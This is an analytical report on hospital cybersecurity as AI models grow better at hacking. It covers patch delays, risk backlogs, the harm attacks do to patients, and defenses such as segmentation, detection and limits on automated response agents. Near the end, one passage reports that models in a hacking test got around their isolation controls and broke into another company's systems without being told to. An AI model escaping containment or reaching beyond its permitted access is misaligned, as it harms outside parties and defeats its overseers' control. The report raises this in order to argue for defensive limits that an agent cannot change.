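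The forecast was somewhat early, at least for hacking ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. No open-weight model had matched Mythos in these tests by the middle of 2026. Later in July, AISI and its US counterpart found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models.

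Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October, GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its hacking index, scored where closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from the publication date, October 16, gives mid-March to mid-April. Mythos Preview appeared within that period, on April 7, so the estimate doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level. AISI's and Epoch's figures come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show that the gap between open-weight and closed models is widening again.

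An average lag is also a poor guide to how long it takes to match an unusually large advance. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Health-ISAC's forecast of an uncontrolled Mythos equivalent by the end of 2026 therefore looks possible but a little early. Its other forecast, that Chinese companies will match Mythos by May 2027, could easily come true.

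A few months' delay is little comfort to hospitals, because an open-weight model can already do some of the work that worries them most. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox security fixes before the finished update reaches users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Even a hospital that installs every update on the day it arrives would have been exposed for a while before it arrived.

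### Testing CHAI's two claims

CHAI says frontier models are shortening attacks "from days to minutes". The published experiments support hours better than minutes. Astra took 41 hours to produce its attack on the public version of the browser, and the attack on the operating system took most of half a day. For the 32-step attack, the 20 hours are an estimate of how long a human would need to work. AISI's summaries don't include how long the models took, so the human and model times can't be compared.

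AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need for the task. In February it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. A higher number means a more capable model, so this figure is not evidence that an attack takes minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks rated at eight hours or more, every time.

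A single step of an attack could realistically take minutes. An agent that already has an exploit could probably recognize an unpatched login page and get through it in that time, though ordinary hacking tools could do the same before Mythos was known. For a whole attack, from the first search to locked systems, CHAI's phrase about minutes is better read as a warning about future attacks. Hospitals should still take it seriously, because a plan that assumes two days to notice an intruder fails against an attack that takes ten hours.

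The claim that AI is "industrializing" ransomware and the theft of PHI is better supported, although ransomware was already an industry. For years, gangs have rented their software to other criminals for a share of the ransom. The need for skilled people limits how many victims a gang can handle at once, and a model could remove that need. Using a model is also cheap. AISI calculated from advertised prices that a full-length attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models didn't complete the attack, but a criminal hoping for a $500,000 ransom could afford many failed attempts.

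An agent that succeeds six times out of ten in an undefended simulation would do worse in real hospitals, and some of its mistakes would set off alarms. A gang might lose its chance at one particular hospital that way, but failures matter less if it tries 200 small ones, because it can still collect from the rest.

The August 2025 case is the best evidence that this can happen, since one person extorted at least 17 organizations using a much weaker model than Mythos. But it is a single case, and it involved stolen data rather than locked systems. To show that the extortion business as a whole had changed, CHAI would need figures on how many health organizations criminals attack, how long they stay inside the networks, and how often AI does the work. The last figure is the hardest to get because hospitals usually can't tell whether AI was involved.

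## Why hospitals are slow to close security holes

An attacker with a frontier model may need only hours to write an exploit, but hospitals plan repairs over weeks. Installing a patch is usually quick. Hospitals spend most of the time waiting for a list of servers, a supplier's reply or a gap in their schedule.

The most detailed evidence comes from an Australian state's health agency, which paid an American company to patch the operating systems on its 1,500 servers. Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, studied the records of the agency's patching meetings from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 of them. Of the 232 completed tasks in the records, 132 (57%) were late. The share for all patches was probably lower, because patches that went in without trouble were less likely to come up in the meetings.

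| Step | Agency's deadline after a patch's release | Share of late tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the patch and downloading it | 2 days | About 16%, together with the next step |
| Finding affected servers and setting priorities | 1 week | See above |
| Testing | 2 weeks | 15% |
| Installing | 4 weeks | 54% |
| Checking that everything still works | Next monthly cycle | 15% |

The agency aimed to install the most urgent patches within 48 hours and had a four-week limit for the rest. The hypothetical 40-bed hospital patches its login program in five days, which is slower than the target for urgent patches but well within the four-week limit.

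### One flaw, step by step

When a researcher finds a flaw in the operating system of the server that delivers a hospital's laboratory results, the hospital first has to learn of it, and the notice will arrive among many others. Software makers and researchers publicly disclosed 100,000 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. NIST, the US standards agency, is asking for advice on how to revise its National Vulnerability Database in response to AI, according to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2026).

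Next, the hospital has to find every machine with the flaw. The Australian teams had no shared online list of their servers and current software versions, so they had to wait for each other to send the details. Their scanning tools also missed some vulnerabilities, and staff had to repeat the work. Late tasks at this step and in testing had the longest average delay, 3.6 months. One team planned to replace an outdated web browser on some servers in a week, but it took 11 months, partly because the contractor's quote needed approval.

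The software maker may not have released a patch yet. On June 12, 2020, one team recorded a warning about a zero-day vulnerability in how its servers handled fonts. Six weeks later, it noted that Microsoft still had not released an update. Until a patch is available, a hospital can only reduce the risk in other ways, such as disconnecting the server from the internet.

When the patch arrives, someone should test it on a copy of the laboratory system. But a participant from the contractor said that some systems had no copy, so the first real test took place on the machines hospitals were using. Staff could also spend a long time looking for the cause of an error before realizing that the patch was faulty.

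Then the hospital has to schedule an interruption, because the server must restart before the patch takes effect. Some patches require several restarts, which may not fit into the usual four-hour slot. Doctors can't get laboratory results from the system during that time, so the people who run the service have to agree to the date. On May 10, 2019, one team asked to move a server's slot because the nightly backup was slowing down the patching, and five weeks later it had received no answer. Another hospital had to delay its patches because of a ban on changes from November 15 to December 3.

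Even installing the patches can take longer than planned. In May 2017, one team had completed only 73% of a planned batch by late morning and had to request two more slots. After another round of patching, hospitals complained that their printers had stopped working, which led to a heated meeting about who should have checked.

Dissanayake and colleagues counted 417 causes for the 132 late tasks, since most tasks had several. Poor coordination and late information from other people made up 42% of the causes. One request went unanswered for five weeks, a delay that better scanning software would not have prevented.

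### Old systems, medical devices and suppliers

A *legacy system* is old software or equipment still in use that its maker no longer updates, or that is hard to update. The Australian teams could upgrade such a system, switch it off or pay the maker to keep producing patches. All three options were expensive, and most of the old systems ran critical medical services, so a failed upgrade could interrupt care. Few employees had the experience to do this work, and tasks had to wait for them, sometimes for several months.

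Medical devices can also outlast the support for their software. A hospital may keep an MRI scanner for 15 years, long after the operating system on its control computer has stopped receiving updates. The hospital often can't install a patch until the manufacturer confirms that the scanner still works correctly with it. Greg Garcia, who directs the HSCC's cybersecurity working group, said in his Senate testimony, *Securing the Future of Health Care* (2025), that many devices arrive with vulnerabilities already in them. The group's members include both hospitals and device makers, so he had little reason to exaggerate this. If nobody can patch a scanner, the hospital has to limit what an intruder could reach from it.

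A hospital has even less control over a flaw in a supplier's own network. It may not know that the flaw exists, and it can't install the patch. Garcia told the Senate that more than half of data breaches at health systems come through business associates, the outside companies that handle patient data for them. The American Hospital Association says that over 80% of stolen patient records were taken from somewhere other than a hospital. This figure can be higher because it counts records rather than breaches, and a large supplier holds records from many hospitals. The association represents hospitals and has an interest in directing blame elsewhere, but its point is sound because a hospital could patch every server it owns and still lose its patients' data.

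Hospitals could check suppliers more carefully before signing a contract. In its 2026 security assessments, Fortified Health Security, which sells security services to health organizations, found weaknesses in how hospitals vet suppliers before buying, monitor them afterwards and get problems fixed (Beaird, 2026, *Third-Party Cyber Risks Expose Healthcare Supply Chain Gaps*).

### Fortified's 6% and the growing backlog

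Fortified also published the most widely quoted figure on this subject. It reported in July 2026 that hospitals had addressed 6.4% of their identified risks in the first quarter of the year, compared with 23.3% a year earlier.

Fortified assesses its clients against a general security framework from NIST and records the weaknesses it finds. The 6% rate is the share of these weaknesses that clients have dealt with, so it describes Fortified's clients rather than a random sample of hospitals. A "risk" can be an unpatched server, but it can also be an unvetted supplier or an account that still works after a nurse has left, so the rate is not the share of software flaws that hospitals patch.

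Sources disagree about which period the comparison covers. Kirk (2026), in *Healthcare’s Cybersecurity Challenge Is No Longer Visibility*, says it covers the first quarter, as does Healthcare Dive. Russell Teague, Fortified's chief security and strategy officer, says it covers the first half of the year (Teague (2026), in *Seeing More, Closing Less*), as does Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Neither Kirk nor Teague says how many clients Fortified assessed or whether they were the same in both years.

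Part of the drop may come from closer examination. Fortified found 60% more critical and high-risk problems at the average organization than a year before, and Teague concedes that the rise in some categories partly reflects deeper examination. If all findings had risen by 60% and hospitals had fixed as many as before, the rate would have fallen from 23% to about 15%. It fell to 6%, so either hospitals fixed fewer problems or minor findings grew much faster than serious ones.

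Fortified sells help to hospitals that can't keep up, so it benefits from a figure showing them falling behind. But data from other industries show a similar trend. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the telecoms company Verizon found that the typical organization faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier, and that the average time to fix one completely had risen from 32 days to 43. Hospitals are probably falling further behind, though likely by less than Fortified reported.

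A hospital that closes findings at a lower rate eventually has a larger backlog. Suppose 1,000 new findings arrive each quarter and the hospital closes a share *f* of those already open. The backlog grows until the hospital closes 1,000 findings a quarter, which happens when the backlog reaches 1,000/*f*.

| New findings per quarter | Share of open findings closed | Backlog settles at about |
|---|---|---|
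| 1,000 | 23% | 4,350 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 16,700 |
| 1,600 | 6% | 26,700 |
| 2,000 | 6% | 33,300 |

In the first two cases the hospital eventually closes the same 1,000 findings a quarter, but the average finding waits about 13 months at a 23% closure rate and more than four years at 6%. If a hospital's rate fell from 23% to 6%, its backlog would grow to only about 7,000 after a year, less than halfway to the new level. Teague reports that identified risks have been open for 345 days on average, which is much closer to the 23% case. Either the drop is too recent to have had its full effect, or Fortified's rate doesn't measure the share of all open findings closed each quarter.

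AI tools that find more flaws increase the number of new findings, the first number in the table. Under the formula, doubling that number doubles the backlog. This is optimistic because the formula assumes that staff close more findings as the backlog grows, which two IT employees can't do. If a hospital can close 600 findings a quarter and 1,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 400 every quarter without leveling off. The share of open findings closed each quarter also keeps falling, even though the staff are working as hard as before.

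However, a large backlog isn't necessarily dangerous. Of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. A hospital with 16,700 open findings on machines that outsiders can't reach may be safer than one with 50 findings that include a hole in its login page. The 1.4% is a minimum, because victims don't detect every attack, and it could rise as models make exploits easier to write. But most of the backlog can still wait while staff fix the few urgent vulnerabilities.

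Some of the most urgent problems don't involve a software flaw. Fortified found that 92% of the health care network domains it examined had an administrator account whose password nobody had changed in more than three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such an account can give an intruder access to much of the network. A hospital could change the password without waiting for a manufacturer, but it would first have to check which programs still use the old one.

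### When the patch causes the outage

A hospital that installed every patch within hours of its release would skip most of the testing. The risks of rushed patching got a lot of attention in November 2026, when technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. The aviation agency's failure stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and that rushing to patch flaws found by AI can itself cause glitches.

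Some of these failures have a stronger connection to AI than others. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. Microsoft traced its own outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix, but it had begun installing that fix over the summer, not in an overnight emergency. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

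Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a company that sells automated security testing, told The Straits Times that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches change components that many other programs depend on, so one mistake can affect many of them. In a hospital, a bad patch can cut off access to laboratory results and patient records, just as an attack can.

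Suppose, for illustration, that a patch has a 1 in 100 chance of knocking out the records system for 12 hours, and that five days of testing would catch the problem. Installing it immediately would cause about seven minutes of downtime on average. If waiting gives attackers a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a three-week outage, the delay would cause about six minutes on average, so the two options are about equally risky. But if criminals are already using the flaw and the chance is 1 in 200, waiting would cause an average of two and a half hours of downtime. The hospital should then patch at once and have paper forms ready in case the patch fails.

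Frontier models strengthen the case for patching quickly, since they raise the chance that somebody will have an exploit within the five days. But a patch for a server deep inside the network may still be worth testing for the full five days, particularly if patients in intensive care depend on that server.

### What an attack does to patients

*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on hospitals from 2016 to 2021 affected patient care. The disruptions included diverted ambulances and delays to scheduled treatment. In 2025 the FBI received reports of 460 ransomware attacks on health care, more than on any other critical sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*.

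The strongest study of deaths, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. The number of patients fell by 17 to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. The study compared attacked hospitals with others that were attacked at least five weeks later. This is a good choice because hospitals that are never attacked may differ in their finances or quality of care.

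Among patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, deaths in the hospital rose by 34 to 38%. Ambulances taking healthier patients elsewhere can't explain this increase, because these patients had already arrived. The increase is relative, so if 3 in 100 such patients would normally die, about 4 in 100 would die during an attack. Younger patients, whom Medicare mostly doesn't cover, might fare differently.

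Ransomware attacks also affect nearby hospitals that weren't attacked. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments next to a health system that was under attack for a month. The two departments had 6,114 visits before the attack and 7,039 during the attack and recovery, an increase of 15%. More ambulances came, patients waited longer, and more left without seeing a doctor. A before-and-after comparison in one city can't exclude other causes, but one would expect these changes if the attacked hospitals were turning patients away.

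The review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites work by Pham and colleagues on hospitals near one hit by a cyberattack. Among patients who had a cardiac arrest outside the hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Such studies usually involve few patients, and one survivor among 22 would give 4.5%. A drop is plausible because minutes matter after a cardiac arrest, but its size is a poor basis for predicting the effects of the next attack.

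The evidence from England is more mixed. WannaCry, ransomware that spread worldwide in May 2017, infected many National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* reports 6% fewer emergency visits per day at infected hospitals and 50% more canceled outpatient appointments than at the others. It found no significant difference in deaths in emergency departments. That analysis of deaths left out patients on the wards, the group in which Neprash and colleagues found the increase, so it doesn't contradict the American result.

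Another English study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, did link WannaCry to higher mortality. Hospitals hit by the attack scored about 7 points higher on a standardized mortality index for 2017. However, the study's main subject was data sharing, and a disruption of about a week seems too short to raise the index for a whole year that much. The affected hospitals may have had other problems, such as old equipment, that made both malware infections and deaths more likely.

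These studies provide convincing evidence that cyberattacks harm patients. The evidence is strongest for patients already in the hospital when an attack begins. The studies don't measure outages caused by faulty patches, which can be much shorter and which hospitals can sometimes plan for.

### Small and rural hospitals

Small hospitals go through the same steps with fewer people. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *On the Edge* (2025) draws on interviews with about 40 executives from rural hospitals, community health centers, nursing facilities and similar organizations. In its summary, the council cites old systems, a lack of staff and trouble adopting even multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It also notes that only 14% of organizations across the whole health care sector, not just small ones, consider their IT security teams fully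 staffed.

TechTarget's *Understaffed, underfunded* reports that several of the executives said they spent 13 to 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity, but those budgets are small. At that rate, a hospital that spends $1 million a year on IT has at most $150,000 for security, which might pay for one specialist and no software. Jackie Mattingly, a consultant who served on the task group, described rural hospitals as having "two to five people doing the work of 20". Her firm sells advice to such hospitals, but Jim Roeder, who runs IT at a rural system in Minnesota and co-led the group, similarly said that everyone at a small rural hospital probably does five different jobs in a day.

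With so few people, each step in fixing a flaw depends on who is at work. The Australian agency's patches stalled when a specialist was on leave or had too many other tasks, even though the agency had a multinational contractor. If one of the 40-bed hospital's two IT employees is away, the other has to read the notices, test the patch, negotiate an hour of downtime with the wards and help a doctor who can't log in.

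Security also competes with patient care for money. Roeder gave the example of a hospital with $2 million that could buy either security software and services or a new CT or MRI scanner, which would bring in patients and revenue. Garcia said many small providers told his group that if they had to choose between a nurse and a security specialist, they would choose the nurse. The council asked for outside support because this choice is reasonable for each hospital on its own.

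The 40 organizations interviewed are not a representative sample, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. TechTarget reported that the executives said they felt largely prepared on the technical side and worried more about how unpredictable future attacks would be, but the council judged such providers "only marginally prepared". Some executives may have been overconfident, but most knew what they needed to do and lacked the people and money to do it. Another list of recommended practices would do little to help them unless it also identified what they could safely leave undone.

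An outage may also do more harm in a rural area. The two urban emergency departments that Dameff and colleagues studied could take in 925 extra visits, though with longer waits. Roeder pointed out that many rural hospitals are the only health care "for miles and miles", so an ambulance that can't stop there faces a long drive.

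## Defending a hospital against AI-assisted attacks

CHAI has not yet published its defensive playbook and has said little about what it will recommend. The coalition wants practices that improve readiness "without adding unnecessary burden", according to its work group page. Brian Anderson's only published example is an AI agent that responds within milliseconds, which he described to Digital Health Insights.

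Government agencies have already published advice on this problem, and the playbook will have to cover much of the same material. The most detailed is the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), which came out eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A week later, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a shorter list, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026). On June 22, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement to business leaders.

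None of this advice is specific to hospitals, and the Five Eyes agencies admit that their recommended actions "are not new". The imaginary 40-bed hospital can therefore start without buying a new kind of product. But its two IT staff have probably heard most of the advice before and lacked the time to follow it.

### Fewer ways in

An attacker on the internet can directly reach only the systems that answer requests from the internet. Hospitals often have more of these than they intended, such as an old test copy of the login program or a web page for managing the firewall. Blocking internet access to these extra systems helps protect the hospital even from flaws that nobody has discovered yet, while patches fix only known flaws.

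Singapore's agency recommends finding every internet-facing test system and disconnecting any that the organization can't put behind strict access controls. New Zealand's NCSC recommends removing unused programs and accounts. Christ Hospital Health Network in Cincinnati is already looking for applications it can do without, its chief information officer told Becker's Hospital Review.

The hospital still needs some outside connections so that doctors can log in remotely and the laboratory can exchange results with other companies. An AI agent can search for exposed machines continuously, so a hospital can no longer count on a forgotten server going unnoticed.

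Multifactor authentication is the most important protection for the remaining connections. The usual example of what happens without it is the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that handles insurance claims and payments. The Colorado Office of eHealth Innovation traces the attack to remote access servers that lacked multifactor authentication. Hospitals canceled procedures, and patients could not fill prescriptions.

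A stolen password alone won't get an attacker past this check, however quickly an agent tries it on different systems. But a fake login page can collect the code as well as the password and pass both to the real site within seconds. Physical security keys resist this trick because they work only with the real site. Neither codes nor keys help if a flaw in the login software lets the attacker skip the check, as in the 40-bed hospital's case.

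A login requirement also does little to stop an attacker who already has a working account. In May, Health-ISAC (2026) warned about a flaw in Ivanti Xtraction, a program that collects data from IT and clinical systems. Attackers had to log in to use the flaw, but Health-ISAC still considered it dangerous because password theft is so common in health care that attackers "are likely already in a position to exploit it". Hospitals therefore have to limit what each account can do and close the accounts of people who have left.

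Strict login checks can interfere with care, because a nurse who logs in dozens of times per shift can't stop to type a code each time. Singapore's agency starts with administrators' pages, network gateways and cloud controls, which is a sensible place for a hospital to start too. For old systems that can't support a second check, it suggests accepting connections only from a list of approved addresses. This blocks other machines, but it doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over an approved one.

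### Segmentation

*Segmentation* means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others. The hospital puts firewalls between groups of machines and allows only the connections each group needs. An MRI scanner, for instance, has to receive a list of patients and send its images to an archive. It does not need to contact the billing office, so the firewall blocks that connection.

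Segmentation matters most for equipment that nobody can patch. Glynn Stanton, who runs IT and security at Yale New Haven Health, told Becker's that hospitals will need it because they rely on old platforms that will never get patches for newly found flaws.

Segmentation also makes an attack longer, because the intruder needs another exploit or password at each boundary. Suppose an AI agent has a 60% chance of crossing each boundary, and three boundaries separate the receptionist's computer from the patient records. If the attempts are independent, the agent reaches the records about 22% of the time. But if the same administrator password works in all four parts of the network, the agent needs to steal it only once, and the other boundaries add almost no protection.

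A faster attacker can also test every permitted connection for a mistake. Hospitals have many, because the records system has to communicate with the laboratory, the pharmacy and the wards. Singapore's agency recommends dividing the network into very small segments "where feasible", but a hospital with two IT staff often won't be able to do this. It could start by separating the backups and the medical devices it can't patch, then add more segments as it replaces equipment.

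### Choosing which patches come first

Both Singapore's and New Zealand's agencies put internet-facing systems first. A hospital could refine this into a simple order:

1. Flaws that attackers are already using, on machines they can reach from the internet. Patch these the same day or disconnect the machine.
2. Other serious flaws on internet-facing machines.
3. Flaws in systems that control many others, such as the server that checks everyone's passwords.
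4. Everything else, in the normal monthly cycle.

This order's weakness is that it depends on knowing which flaws attackers use. When an exploit takes only hours to write, a flaw can move from the second group to the first overnight. A zero-day has no patch, so the hospital has to rely on its other protections.

Hospitals lose most of their time to coordination, so they can gain a lot by agreeing on interruptions in advance. Luis Taveras, chief digital and information officer at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, told Becker's that Jefferson is arranging same-day patching windows with the people who run its services. UNC Health has warned its clinical teams to expect maintenance at shorter notice. Denise Anderson, Health-ISAC's chief executive, advises hospitals in the organization's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes* to plan how they will take devices offline to patch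 them. The 40-bed hospital could agree on a fixed hour each night when IT staff may restart the login server without asking again.

### Detection and false alarms

Some detection programs look for known malicious files, and others look for unusual behavior. If a receptionist's computer normally contacts five machines a day and suddenly tries 200 in a minute, the second kind of program raises an alarm. Singapore's agency recommends watching for automated searches of the network and for attacks that progress faster than a human could manage. An agent's speed can reveal it, although an attacker can instruct it to work slowly.

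Irregular's tests are somewhat encouraging because GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection. But detection only helps if someone responds to the alert, and *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that health care security teams lack the capacity to monitor all their new technology.

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 device sessions a day, where a session is one period of a device being connected to the network, and one of those sessions is malicious. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal sessions would raise about 10 false alarms a day and at most one real one.

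| Type of session | Number per day | Share flagged | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 0.1% | 10.00 |

The hospital gets about 11 alarms a day, ten of them false. The chance that an alarm is real is 0.99 / (0.99 + 10.00), or 9%.

One malicious session a day is a pessimistic assumption for most hospitals. If there were one a month, the same detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each real alarm. Catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change the ratio. Reducing the share of normal sessions that the detector flags would help far more. If it flagged only 0.01% of them, the hospital with one attack a day would have about one false alarm for each real alarm.

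A hospital with a security team can manage eleven alarms a day, which take less than three hours at 15 minutes each. At the 40-bed hospital, an alarm at 2 a.m. on a Sunday might wait until Monday, so somebody has to decide what the software is allowed to do until then.

### Automated response

An automated response could lock an account, disconnect a computer or block a connection as soon as the detector raises an alarm. Anderson had this kind of measure in mind. It would work at night and stop an intruder who moves faster than the staff can.

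Few situations call for a response within milliseconds. Singapore's agency asks organizations to detect and respond to stolen passwords "within minutes rather than hours". A large AI model usually needs seconds to read a log and answer, so any faster response would have to come from a simpler program. The strongest case for responding within seconds is ransomware that has already started locking files, because more data is lost every minute, but ordinary security software can already stop it.

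If the alarm has a 9% chance of being real, a hospital that disconnects before anyone has checked will be wrong about ten times for every time it is right. Disconnecting at once is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten times as much harm when the alarm is real as it causes when the alarm is false.

An office computer easily meets that test. If each false alarm interrupts a billing clerk for 15 minutes, ten of them lose two and a half hours of work, which is a small loss compared with letting in an intruder who might shut down the hospital for weeks.

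The answer is different for a screen where nurses watch 20 patients' heart rhythms. The bedside monitors may keep working when the screen loses its connection, but a nurse at the desk could miss a dangerous change. If 5% of the hospital's sessions involve systems like this, the detector would wrongly disconnect one roughly 180 times a year. If one in 1,000 of those interruptions seriously harmed a patient, the hospital would seriously harm someone every five or six years. A system of 20 such hospitals would seriously harm three or four patients a year.

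A human check helps even if the person is no better than the software at recognizing an attack, because an IT employee can call the ward before disconnecting the screen. The nurses can then go to the bedsides, and the interruption is much less dangerous because the staff expect it.

Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, proposes setting an agent's permissions by what it could break and whether anyone can reverse the damage, rather than by how sensitive its data is. This is a good principle for defensive agents. The Health Sector Coordinating Council planned something similar for AI tools in general. Its *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025) describes a five-level scale of autonomy for matching human oversight to a system's risk. CHAI could combine the two ideas in rules like these:

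| Action | Can staff undo it? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Record the session and alert someone | Nothing to undo | The agent, on any system |
| Make a remote user log in again | Yes, in a minute | The agent |
| Disconnect an office computer for 15 minutes | Yes | The agent |
| Block a medical device's internet connection | Usually | The agent, if staff have already confirmed that the device works safely without it |
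| Disconnect a heart monitor, the laboratory system or patient records | Yes, but not the harm to a patient in the meantime | IT together with the senior clinician on duty |
| Erase a computer or delete files | No | A person, after saving a copy |

A machine's label isn't always enough to choose a row. An office computer, for example, may also send medication orders to the pharmacy. Clinical staff would have to review the list of machines before the hospital turned the agent on, and again whenever a department changed how it worked.

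The agent also needs a limit on how many machines it can disconnect. If a faulty update raised the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 5%, the agent would cut off 500 sessions in a day. An attacker could also make normal machines look suspicious so that the agent shut down the hospital's own systems. With a limit of, say, five machines an hour, the agent would have to stop and call someone. During a real attack that limit might be too low, so the person on call needs an easy way to raise it.

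These limits should be built into the network, where the agent can't change them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. They were running with reduced safeguards in a test of hacking ability, so a defensive product should be less likely to do this. Still, an agent with permission to disconnect machines across a hospital would be valuable to an intruder who took control of it. Guidance from the Five Eyes countries on securing AI agents in critical infrastructure emphasizes oversight and continuous risk assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*.

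A second detector could make automatic action safer. If it confirmed 95% of the real attacks the first detector flags and only 5% of the false alarms, the hospital would have about one false alarm every two days, and 65% of confirmed alarms would be real. However, the hospital would miss 6% of attacks instead of 1%. The improvement would be smaller if both detectors tended to raise the same false alarms, as they might when a nurse covers an unfamiliar ward at night.

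The rules also have to cover what happens when nobody answers. At night, the 40-bed hospital has a nurse in charge but no IT staff on site. If an alarm involves the laboratory system, the agent could call the IT manager at home and then the nurse, who would have a one-page guide to when disconnecting is safe. In *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue*, Josephson (2026) similarly advises hospitals to decide beforehand who can isolate a service and what evidence would justify it.

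### Backups and downtime procedures

If an attacker locks the hospital's files, staff can erase the affected machines and restore the data from a backup. Attackers try to destroy the backups first, so the hospital needs at least one copy that its ordinary administrator accounts can't change or delete, such as one on a disk that staff disconnect after each backup.

A faster attack can make recovery easier in one respect. If an intruder spends a month in the network before locking anything, the last 30 daily backups may contain the intruder's tools, and staff have to check each one or go back to an older copy. An intruder who finishes in ten hours has less time to contaminate the backups. But a fast attacker may reach a backup disk during the few hours when it is connected.

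Restoring everything takes time even when the backup is intact. Copying 50 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about four and a half days, not counting the time to rebuild the servers and check that the programs work. The hospital needs to know which systems to restore first, and it can only find out how long they take by doing a trial restore of each one, since opening a few files from the backup doesn't show this.

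Until the systems are working again, patients depend on downtime procedures. ASPR points hospitals to federal guidance on keeping these procedures up to date. The Greater New York Hospital Association's *Cyber Disruption Toolkit* (2024) covers clinical teams as well as departments such as finance and security, and includes planning for long outages.

Josephson explains how such plans fail. A backup website for patient records is useless if staff log in through an identity service that the attack disabled. A manual method that works for an hour may be impossible to sustain for several days. Josephson recommends following a familiar task, such as getting a laboratory result to the doctor who must act on it, and asking the people involved what they would do at each step if a connection failed. Exercises should also include entering the paper records into the computers afterwards.

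A hospital can quickly cut its link to an outside laboratory during an attack, but reconnecting takes longer because the hospital has to decide what proof it needs before trusting the laboratory's systems again. Josephson advises agreeing in advance on that proof and on who can judge it. Otherwise, a disconnection that took one minute could leave doctors without electronic results for weeks.

Paper charts work the same way however fast the attack is, but staff may get less warning. Health-ISAC's Errol Weiss also fears attacks on several hospitals at once. A plan to send ambulances to the nearest hospital fails if that hospital is also offline, so the 40-bed hospital should arrange a second destination and keep enough supplies to treat some patients who would normally go elsewhere.

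### Speed or recovery

Hospital leaders disagree about how much to rely on responding faster. In Health-ISAC's account of the sector's worries about Mythos, Weiss said the speed of AI-assisted attacks "will outpace human scale defense unless we change how we operate". Robert Eardley, the chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland, told Becker's that software may soon change every night, and that hospitals will need fully automated testing to install patches immediately. Anderson's agent is another example of this approach.

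Scott Dresen of Corewell Health assumes that some attacks will succeed. He told Becker's that his strategy "is built around being able to withstand and recover from" fast, automated attacks, "not just prevent them". The Five Eyes agencies expect the AI abilities behind such attacks to become broadly available within the year, CyberScoop reported, but they cite no evidence for this in their statement.

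The two camps overlap a good deal. Taveras wants same-day patching but is also strengthening Jefferson's recovery plans, and Dresen wants better basic security and safer suppliers. The Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies recommend faster patching and more use of AI, and tell leaders to assume breaches will occur. The disagreement matters when a hospital has money or staff time for only one more project.

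If a hospital has a 10% chance each year of an attack that shuts it down for three weeks, it can expect an average of 2.1 days of outage a year. Halving either the chance of an attack or the length of the outage would reduce that average to about one day. The better project is the one that can do this more cheaply and reliably.

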